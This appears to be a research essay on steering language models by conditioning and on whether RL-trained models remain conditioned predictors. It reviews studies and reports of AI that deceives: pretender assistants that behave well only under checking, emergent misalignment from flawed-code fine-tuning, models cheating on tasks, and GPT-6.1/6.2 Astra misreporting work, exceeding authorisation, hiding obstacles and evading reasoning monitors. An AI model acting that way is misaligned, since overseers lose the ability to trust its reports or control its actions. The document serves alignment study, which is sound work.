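Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who guesses at random would be right 50% of the time. More capable judges did better on most of the question sets, but Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions didn't get harder, so stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents produced more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

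These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so using more steps makes each one safer by narrowing its gap but also creates more chances to fail. In the researchers' model, if skill at the game rises at the same rate as general capability for both sides, and the game favours overseers enough to make a contest across a 400-point gap even, one step across that gap succeeds 50% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps raises the overall success rate to about 58%, but using three lowers it to about 56%. If the game gives overseers no advantage, one step succeeds about 9% of the time and two steps about 6%.

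The percentages in the table are rough extrapolations. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, and the experiments, run in early 2025, used models now far behind the frontier. Engels and colleagues told the opponents to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and they never ran a sequence of nested steps. Their calculation multiplies the success rates as if the steps were independent. But an overseer that misses a flaw might pass it on to the model it helps to train, which would then be a poor judge of the same flaw in its successor.

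## How is a single model conditioned to behave safely?

When a developer conditions a single model, the difficulty is in choosing a condition that separates safe behaviour from everything else the model can produce. The developer doesn't have to divide the work or combine verdicts on its parts.

The simplest way to condition a model is to give it a prompt. The prompt leaves the model unchanged but restricts it to texts that begin with the prompt, so what the model writes next depends on which of those texts are likely.

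### Predicting the world behind the text

Knowing where a text came from helps predict how it continues. Suppose that careful public health institutes wrote 2% of the medical reports in the training data. Half of their reports open with detailed rules for including studies, but only 0.5% of other reports do. If a report opens this way, the chance that an institute wrote it rises from 2% to 67%. If the next page has an unrelated feature that is ten times as common in the institutes' reports as in others, the chance rises to 95%. A model that predicts well will continue the report roughly as a mixture of the possible authors would, weighted by these probabilities.

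Hubinger and colleagues extend this reasoning from the author to the rest of the world. What people write depends on what happens around them, so a good enough predictor needs some model of events, people, and the process that turned their writing into training data. They compare that process to a camera. The predictor infers what state of the world would have produced the text so far, then predicts what the camera would show next.

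These inferences can go from later events to earlier ones. For example, if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there yesterday. They can also cover the time between two events. If a prompt shows a researcher starting a project and then the title page of a paper dated a year later, the model has to predict what the researcher learned in between. This is why the approach might produce work that is valuable as well as safe.

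A prompt of this kind is an observation conditional, which sets a condition on what the data would show rather than on what is true in the world. A developer can specify that a page carries the institute's name, but not that the institute wrote it. In an example Hubinger and colleagues take from earlier work, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera without changing what the camera shows. Conditioning on facts directly would require access to the model's information about the world that produced its data, and getting that access is a separate research problem.

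One experiment compared two prompts on a version of GPT-3.5. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution. When the same title was labelled as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. The label changed what kind of document the model predicted, but a document presented as a solution may not contain one. The evidence is also limited because each prompt was tried only once, and OpenAI had already fine-tuned the model.

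Adding observations can make a condition more precise. The ministry's prompt could include favourable reviews of the report by other institutes, or news stories about its findings. Developers could also mark training documents with their dates and web addresses, so that a prompt could specify a page from a particular site. This would help exclude fiction and parody, although someone could still fake a web address.

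It is hard to foresee what a model will infer from a condition. Hubinger gives the example of a prompt that shows him leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that has learned little about him might infer that he is going home to his family, but one that has learned that he grew up there might infer that there has been an earthquake.

### Why predict people?

Most developers ask language models to play an AI assistant. Hubinger and colleagues think this is dangerous for a predictive model, because the model would predict what an AI system would write, and that AI system may not be safe. They expect text written by people, even unusual people, to be fairly safe. They therefore propose having the model predict the most useful work that capable people would produce.

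Conditioning the model to predict human work limits it to what people could conceivably do, and asking for more brings back the risk that it will predict what an AI would produce. But the limit is higher than for a model that only imitates particular people, because a predictor can combine what it has learned to produce the work of a researcher who never existed, with better colleagues and more time than any real researcher had.

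A model that predicts a person also makes an awkward assistant. If a user asks whether they are talking to a human, the model will falsely say yes, because that is how the person it predicts would answer. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having the model predict a human who is pretending to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the answers. They admit that the conditions needed for these fixes may be strange enough to make the model predict an unsafe AI instead.

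### Prompting and context distillation

In an early experiment at Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used an approach that Hubinger and colleagues would later advise against. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate AI assistant, and put all 4,600 words before each user's question. The models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters and no other training as assistants.

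The prompt improved the models' choices on about 200 comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It also made their text less toxic (rude or abusive), and the largest models benefited most when the text they had to continue was toxic. None of the example conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, as one would expect if they had inferred a character from the examples and predicted how that character would act. On programming tests, the prompt worsened the smaller models' performance but improved that of the two largest.

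A long prompt requires extra computation each time it is used and takes up space in the model's input. Fine-tuning on the prompt would avoid both problems but has a different effect. In a demonstration by Askell and colleagues, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the same list doesn't start by predicting 64, because it has learned that such lists are common, not that it is partway through one.

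They proposed context distillation to get the effect of a prompt without including it. The original model, p₀, predicts text X with the prompt C in view. A copy, p_θ, sees X without the prompt and trains to make the same predictions. Training minimises

KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)),

which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The copy then behaves by default as though the prompt were there. On many of the tests it did about as well as the prompted model, but people who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

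Askell and colleagues didn't expect prompting to be enough. They wanted an assistant to be honest about its abilities, and a model that imitates a modest expert might still offer to book a flight when it has no way to do so. Prompting might also fail to raise a model's performance above the level in its training data. But people can read a prompt, which makes it the easiest kind of condition to inspect.

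### Labelling the training data

Developers can label examples of the behaviour they want before the model learns from them, instead of searching for a prompt that implies good behaviour. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this method, called conditional training, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the training data. The researchers put a "good" marker before those that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learned from all of the data, and when the researchers used the model, they began its input with the good marker.

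Removing the bad text would also stop a model from imitating it, but the model couldn't learn anything else from that text. The researchers compared these two methods, three others and ordinary pretraining on how well the models avoided toxic text, protected personal information and followed a style guide for code. All the models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens.

Models with ordinary pretraining produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0141 on a scale from 0 to 1, and conditional training reduced this to 0.0011. The conditionally trained models matched ordinary ones on tests of language understanding but were worse at writing working code. Filtering out bad text reduced general ability more than conditional training did on two of the three tasks.

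Labelling from the start also worked better than fine-tuning later. The score for leaked personal information was 0.0013 when the model saw the labels throughout training, 0.0018 when it saw them only in the second half, and 0.0023 when it saw them only in the last tenth. This is some evidence that keeping bad behaviour separate as a model learns it is easier than suppressing it afterwards.

But the good marker is an observation conditional too. It means only that the scorer rated a sentence as good, and a harmful sentence can get that rating. Korbak and colleagues used the same scorers to label the data and to evaluate the results, so the experiment couldn't reveal harms that the scorers missed. They also had another model write prompts designed to provoke bad output. After ten rounds, conditional training did up to ten times better than ordinary pretraining on toxicity and personal information,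 but its scores were still getting worse. The models were tiny even for 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

### Asking for a level of reward

A developer may want finer control than the two levels of good and bad. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained models on records of games and simulated robots, in which each action came with the total reward that followed it. To use the model, a person chooses a target reward and the model predicts an action that would fit it. If the target is 10 and the action earns 3, the target for the next action is 7.

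In one toy example, the model had to find the shortest path through a network after being trained only on random walks. Each step reduced the reward by one point, so a higher remaining reward meant a shorter route to the goal. When the researchers asked for the highest plausible reward at each step, the model produced shortest paths that nobody had demonstrated.

On nine standard datasets of simulated movement, the decision transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, against 63.9 for a leading conventional method. On four Atari games, it was roughly level with that method on three and much worse on the fourth. Chen and colleagues also trained imitators on only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the data. In most environments, a decision transformer trained on all the data was competitive with the best of these imitators, so conditioning on a high reward can replace selecting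 good examples.

Decision transformers can find a good example more easily than they can combine the good parts of several. If one record has a fast first half and another has a fast second half, the ideal answer joins those two halves. This problem is known as trajectory stitching, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the central limitation of decision transformers. *DT-JEPA* (2026) reviews later versions, which often condition on something richer than a reward, such as a demonstration of the task or a desired future state.

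Conditioning on a high return can also lead a model to choose actions that succeed only by luck. Suppose a safe investment always returns 1, while a gamble returns 10 a tenth of the time and loses everything otherwise. Every record with a return of 10 comes from a gamble, so a model conditioned on that return will choose the gamble, even though its user will lose everything nine times out of ten.

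Choosing a reward level is attractive for safety because the level can be moderate. Suppose a developer keeps only outputs with at least the chosen reward, and these make up a share q of the model's ordinary outputs. This gives a quantilizer, a design that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as an alternative to maximising. Rescaling multiplies the probability of each remaining output by 1/q, so with q = 10%, no output becomes more than ten times as likely. An output that the original model would produce once in a million attempts can come up at most once in 100,000. A system that maximises reward has no such limit, since it could pick the one-in-a-million output every time if that scored highest.

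Hubinger and colleagues note that a decision transformer given a chosen reward is effectively a quantilizer. But the user can also ask for a reward far above any in the data, where the model has no examples to follow. The researchers therefore consider decision transformers more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when used carelessly.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes a model the most, and at first it looks nothing like conditioning. If training only maximises reward, the best model produces only the highest-scoring text, or a mixture of texts that tie for the highest score. A model that answered everything with the same harmless sentence could get a perfect safety score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen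 even if the reward perfectly captured what people want.

A KL penalty changes the problem. Let π₀ be the original model, π the model in training, r(x) the reward for text x, and β the strength of the penalty. Training now maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E_π is the average over texts that π writes, and KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log π(x) − log π₀(x) over the same texts. To find the best π, define a new distribution

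π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β[log π*(x) − log π₀(x) + log Z]. When this replaces r(x) in J(π), the terms in π₀ cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is optimal. Under π*, each text's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(r(x)/β).

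Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are safe, and safe text gets a reward of 1 while unsafe text gets 0. The odds of safe to unsafe text start at 1 to 4, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of outputs that are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.98% |

Since all safe texts get the same reward, their relative probabilities stay the same. The optimal model therefore still produces varied text instead of repeating one sentence. As β approaches zero, the model's distribution approaches P(x | safe), the result of conditioning on safety.

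This is Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The match is exact if β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that x has the desired property. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) adapts the proof to whole sequences of states instead of single texts, the form that matters for agents.

In the same example, a developer could also leave the model unchanged, generate texts and throw away the unsafe ones. Getting a safe text would take five attempts on average, and the accepted texts would follow P(x | safe) exactly. Korbak and colleagues treat this as another way of solving the same problem. A developer has to decide what distribution they want and then find a way to sample from it, and either step can fail without the other.

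The proof describes the best possible result of training, and an actual training run may not reach it. In experiments that Hubinger and colleagues cite, an explicit KL penalty achieved no higher true reward than stopping training early at the same distance from the original model. Whether trained models behave like conditioned predictors is therefore an empirical question.

### What a reward leaves open

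A model may do perfectly in this training without learning the condition the developer had in mind. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of rewarding a model for being helpful. The model might learn to predict a helpful AI, or an AI that is pretending to be helpful. Both predictions earn the same reward if the two AIs would write the same answers in training.

Suppose the original model gives 10% of its probability to a helpful author, 1% to a pretender, and the rest to unhelpful authors. The first two always get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. With β = 0.25, the formula above gives the helpful author 79% and the pretender 8%. Most outputs now come from the helpful author, as intended, but training has also made the pretender about eight times as likely. A smaller β would remove the unhelpful authors without changing the ten-to-one ratio between the other two.

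Training could separate the two authors only with a case where they behave differently and the people or programs giving the reward can tell. The pretender might write flawless reports whenever a reviewer could check them and leave out an inconvenient study when nobody could, so more training on reports that reviewers can check wouldn't help.

Less sinister ambiguities are probably more common. A model rewarded for beautiful images might learn what is beautiful, what a particular rater likes, or how to flatter the rater. Human judgments are also noisy. In two studies of RLHF that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with each other about which text was better only 68% and 72% of the time.

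Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking raters for the probability that an output has a clear yes-or-no property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. The condition then at least has a definite meaning. If that isn't possible, they suggest keeping the reward within fixed bounds. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.25, the optimum can't change the relative probability of any two texts by more than a factor of 55. Neither method distinguishes a helpful author from a good imitation of one.

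A prompt can be ambiguous in the same way, but anyone can read it and consider who else might have written it. Training on a reward instead stores the condition in the model's weights. Methods that change a model more deeply can select behaviour that would be hard to describe in a prompt, but they also make it harder to check what they have selected.

### The case for using the pretrained model as it is

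Hubinger and colleagues argue that conditioning should require little extra from developers, because they already train large predictive models and then select behaviour from them. In early 2023, pretraining used most of the computation and seemed to produce most of a model's ability. A careful developer could start from the same model as everyone else and choose conditions more cautiously. Composition requires more, because information can be lost at each handoff between parts and many parts need checking.

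The argument depends on fine-tuning being a form of conditioning. If fine-tuning turns the model into something other than a predictor, developers would have to stop or change their usual methods, and the approach could become expensive. This worry is more serious than it was in 2023, because developers of reasoning models now rely on large amounts of reinforcement learning.

A predictor could also be less capable than an agent built from the same model. An agent can make long-term plans, but a predictor can also produce them by predicting a good human planner, at least for tasks within human reach. A predictor may use capacity on details that don't matter, such as which of two synonyms an author would choose. Hubinger and colleagues think a prompt that specifies the style and format would mostly solve this problem.

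Hubinger and colleagues are less confident about written reasoning. Models do better on hard problems when they work through them in steps, but a model that predicts a person will choose steps that suit a person. Those steps may not suit the model, which could find some human tasks easy and others hard. Asking the predicted person to plan around an AI's strengths would help, but it would also introduce AI systems into the world the model is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues call this a serious problem overall.

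The ease of conditioning a model is also a drawback, because someone who wants a less cautious system can give the same model a different prompt instead of training a new one. A developer that finds a safe way to condition the model would therefore need to control who can use it and how, or benefit from the safe version before others use the model carelessly.

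## Do trained models behave like conditioned predictors?

The case for conditioning a model with a reward depends on the model still being a predictor afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues call this assumption the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. If it is true, a model trained with RLHF predicts text from its pretrained distribution under a particular condition, and has not become an agent with aims of its own.

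If the hypothesis is true, a developer can choose a condition that seems safe and design a reward to select it. If training has instead produced an agent that pursues high reward, or one that pursues another goal and behaves well to get through training, changing the condition gives it no reason to drop that objective. Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. They point out that if it is false, every method that relies on RLHF has a problem, because developers would have no particular reason to expect an honest model. A developer could also try to train something other than a predictor and get a conditioned predictor anyway.

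### Two routes to an agent

Hubinger and colleagues think that pretraining alone is fairly unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, because its objective is simple, it gives the model little reason to learn about its own situation, and it doesn't directly reward plans whose benefits come later. They expect reinforcement learning to weaken these protections and describe two ways it could produce an agent.

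The first story begins with planning machinery, which a model needs to predict people because people make plans. Early in RLHF, the model might predict what a very helpful agent would write. But the reward covers only this agent, not the full range of text that the model used to predict. Training could therefore keep the agent's planning machinery, use it to choose the model's outputs directly, and discard the rest of the machinery for prediction. This story assumes high path dependence, meaning that the end result of training depends heavily on what the model learned first.

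Under low path dependence, training tends to find the simplest model that earns the reward, regardless of where it started. The trained model has to store its condition in its weights, and a full description of a helpful, honest assistant with good judgment might take up a lot of space. An agent with a simple goal might need less space, since it could work out what the trainers wanted in each case and provide it for its own reasons.

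Hubinger and colleagues think the hypothesis is much more likely to hold under high path dependence, because the final model then depends more on having started as a predictor. Developers could mix ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF, or add a KL penalty, so that the model has to remain good at general prediction. This is supported by the proof that, with a KL penalty, the ideal result is a Bayesian update, if real training comes close to the ideal. The second route has no comparable remedy, although developers could avoid RLHF and steer the model with prompts and written reasoning.

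### The Assistant as a character

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) have since described a related idea that is easier to test in *The Persona Selection Model*. They claim that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training (everything developers do to the model afterwards) then refines one persona called the Assistant, which users mostly deal with. They say that others had the idea first and that they are naming it and collecting the evidence.

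The persona selection model makes a weaker claim than the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. Even if post-training gave the Assistant traits that no condition on the pretrained model would produce, the Assistant's traits could still explain most of what users see. Marks and colleagues discuss the stricter view that fine-tuning is conditioning, and find it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

Their model also predicts that training the Assistant to give a particular answer will make it more like the sort of character who would give that answer in that situation.

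Some of the evidence comes from behaviour that developers had no apparent reason to reward. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains why people crave sugar, it refers to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. In one test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued that its goal was to make paperclips, the stock example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI. Claude's training probably did not reward an interest in paperclips, but a model predicting what an AI with a secret goal would think might well mention them.

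Models can also learn about a character from plain statements. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Sparse autoencoders split a network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. An autoencoder trained on a pretrained model usually still works after the model is post-trained, so most of the concepts seem to survive post-training. Some features are active when people in the pretraining text are being sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. If researchers strengthen one of these features during a conversation, the Assistant starts to behave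 the same way.

Another team found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much a model is acting as the Assistant. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent Assistant-like human characters. Pushing the activity the opposite way made models respond as if they were not AIs, and emotional conversations could cause a smaller shift of the same kind. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find too much evidence for Marks and colleagues' own view, because features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned in post-training.

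### Whether the character is all there is

Models sometimes behave in ways that don't much resemble any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was true, answered that it was false, and then apologised and said it was true. Researchers can also use automated search to find near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to think of a character such a string would persuade. Marks and colleagues argue that in these cases the underlying model is trying to portray the Assistant but doing it badly, like an actor given contradictory directions.

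That may well be right, but it makes the persona selection model harder to refute, since almost any strange behaviour could be explained as a poor portrayal of the character. Marks and colleagues do say what would count against it. An author who hid coded messages in a character's lines would be using the lines for something other than portraying the character, and evidence that a language model does something similar would be a real problem for their view.

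In the main rival view, the model is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster wearing a friendly mask. It has its own aims, possibly very alien ones, and plays the Assistant only as a means to them. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters inside it. If the shoggoth view is right, studying the Assistant won't let developers predict what the system will do in an unfamiliar situation, because the model could stop playing that role.

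An intermediate possibility is that training produces a simple mechanism for choosing among personas. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer and nobody asks Alice, so neither persona lies. The system still deceives the user, and an inspector who looked only for dishonest personas would miss the deception.

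The experiments so far are evidence against the extreme versions of both views. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. A pretrained predictor would do much the same, and they saw no sign of a hidden agent with its own agenda.

But in another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a coin flip in a way that a pure predictor shouldn't. The researchers wrote a user's message that promised a harmless probability question if the coin landed heads, and a request for help with poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The same preference appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the pretrained model typically gave each result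 about a 50% chance. The Assistant's preferences may have affected the model's predictions about everything else, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence is enough to tell which explanation is right, and they are unsure how complete their account is.

### Giving the model better AIs to predict

If the Assistant draws on the AI characters in the pretraining text, changing those characters should change the Assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic news articles, research papers, stories and other documents about AIs in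 high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the same kinds of scenario as 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect would extend to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

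| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. One likely reason is that many of the good documents show an AI considering the harmful action and deciding against it, whereas the filtered model had read almost nothing about AIs in such situations. Adding bad examples made a small difference on the matching questions and none on the held-out ones.

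The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, fine-tuning them on 2.15 million conversations and training them further on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples.

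The model that had read about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. This fits poorly with the simple idea that models become whatever they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear picture of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

Developers could use the method without restarting training. When the researchers added the good documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the final rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. The method lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Scores on some tests fell further. For example, the model trained with good documents throughout scored 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning, compared with 66% for the ordinary model. The researchers did only one training run for each condition,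 so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Choosing at random in this test would produce the misaligned answer half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% looks more like a weak preference for the aligned answer than a disposition to misbehave. The 9% does reflect a strong preference, but only between two written options, one of which may openly describe fooling the evaluators. A model could learn that AIs in this sort of text choose the nicer option and still behave differently in a long task with tools. These models weren't capable enough to be tested on such tasks, and their post-training didn't include the reinforcement learning that developers use for reasoning models.

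Hubinger and colleagues wanted models to avoid predicting AIs, whereas Tice and colleagues accept that the model will predict an AI and try to improve the one it predicts.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of fine-tuning could change a model's character for the worse. They trained GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant put security flaws into the code without being asked and without telling the user. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that 20% of answers were misaligned on ordinary questions and 65% when the prompts had features of a coding task.

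The persona selection model explains this as an inference about who would write such code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially assigns a 1% probability to the assistant being malicious and a 99% probability to it being competent and well-meaning. A malicious assistant inserts flaws 90% of the time, and a competent, well-meaning one does so 1% of the time. One piece of flawed code raises the probability of malice to 48%, and a second raises it to 99%. A malicious assistant would also give bad medical advice, so the change extends beyond code.

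Researchers have found some direct support for this inside GPT-4o. One feature controls much of the emergent misalignment. The misbehaviour becomes more common when they strengthen the feature and less common when they weaken it. The same feature is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

The explanation also suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training data that makes the bad behaviour acceptable or expected. Developers leave the instruction out when they use the model. If the user asks for flawed code, perhaps to teach a class about security, both assistants will write it, so the code is no longer evidence of malice and the chance of malice in the example stays at 1%. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by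 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning on production tasks, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this remedy and two others, and found that models could still misbehave in certain contexts after any of the three. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The table shows the results for models trained on flawed code.

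| Attempted fix | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix the code with ordinary conversations (20% code) | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mix the code with ordinary conversations (20% code) | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Train on 10,000 good conversations afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Have users request the code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

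Further training on good conversations nearly solved the problem here, and the teaching requests left GPT-4o with only 0.3% misaligned answers in the matching context. Mixing did much worse, and it is also the case most like ordinary development, where a few bad examples may slip in among many good ones. A developer who doesn't know about them wouldn't know which questions to ask, and the usual tests would show no problem.

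This is partly how a conditioned predictor should behave. A training set that combines flawed code with friendly conversations is consistent with an assistant who is pleasant in conversation but malicious when coding. The conditioning hypothesis could therefore be true of an unsafe model.

The results for inoculation prompting are harder to reconcile with a model that selects characters by meaning. The training dataset had 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 in a distinctive format, in which the assistant answered personal questions as Adolf Hitler might have. Models trained on it said they were Hitler 31% of the time when asked for their name in the same format. The researchers then trained ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Seven of them said they were Hitler in at most 1% of their answers without the instruction, but almost every time with it.

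More surprisingly, telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. A model that inferred a character from that instruction would make Hitler less likely. These models seem to have learned to react to some of the words, which is closer to a crude association than to an inference about character. The effect varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt worked much better because the persona returned only when the wording was very similar.

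Two changes that brought the experiments closer to Anthropic's training reduced the problem. After training on another model's confident wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time under the inoculation prompt. Training it on its own wrong answers instead lowered the rate to 11.6%. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, keeping the written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they don't show how common the problem is in models that developers release.

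### How far reinforcement learning could go

A network can learn to pursue goals without imitating anyone. Programs have learned to play chess and Go far better than people by starting from random weights and training only on games against themselves. They had no training text, so their play can't be explained by a character in it. It therefore matters how much of a language model's behaviour still comes from pretraining after extended reinforcement learning.

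Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think that much of a trained model's behavior is like that of a conditioned predictor. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the model already has. The studies they cite disagree about this. In one, models struggled to learn codes that were rare in their pretraining data, but in another, small models learned to solve difficult chess puzzles that had seemed beyond them. Second, a model that can already simulate people can easily earn reward for acting like a helpful person, and training tends to reuse abilities the model already has.

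Marks and colleagues expect the first reason to weaken as post-training gets longer. The second could weaken if developers trained models on work unlike anything a person does, such as running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. Developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues didn't find that the persona selection model had become worse at predicting what AI assistants do. This is their impression from working closely with AI models, and they haven't measured it. They also think it plausible that the persona selection model will become much less useful in future.

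The experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues are more informative because they involved reinforcement learning in a realistic setting. Models that learned to cheat on their tasks became misaligned more broadly. Later RLHF on chat-like prompts removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents. Training could have selected a dishonest character or produced an agent that sought reward. The success of inoculation prompting favours the first explanation. If the models had learned to seek reward, telling them that cheating was acceptable shouldn't have changed their behaviour elsewhere so much.

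### The GPT-6.1 Astra case

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In internal tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them first.

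Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. This improvement may be connected. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still having it push through obstacles.

A reward for finishing tasks could plausibly cause both changes under either account of the model. Training might have selected a familiar human type, the driven employee who cuts corners and then writes a flattering report. Or it might have produced an agent that cares about completing the task and treats permission and honest reporting as obstacles. Both would overstep their instructions and misreport their work, so we can't tell them apart from this behaviour alone.

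The public evidence is also thin. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI still had to investigate the cause when it announced the decision. The case shows that a newer, more capable model can be less honest about its work than its predecessor, and that OpenAI's tests could detect this before release. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible, let alone that the model had aims of its own.

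OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, after what Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as nearly two months of work on stronger safeguards. The reporting problem remained. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

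GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues had expected reinforcement learning to give models more incentive to understand their own situation, an understanding a model would need to deceive its developers on purpose. A model can recognise a test without intending to deceive anyone, but its good behaviour in that test is then weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

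OpenAI could learn more by comparing saved versions of one model from different points in its reinforcement learning. If a persona explains the misreporting, features that pretraining linked to dishonest people should become more active as the misreporting increases, and training prompts that permit overstepping should reduce how far the habit spreads. If neither happened, it would be more likely that the misreporting came from an agent produced by training.

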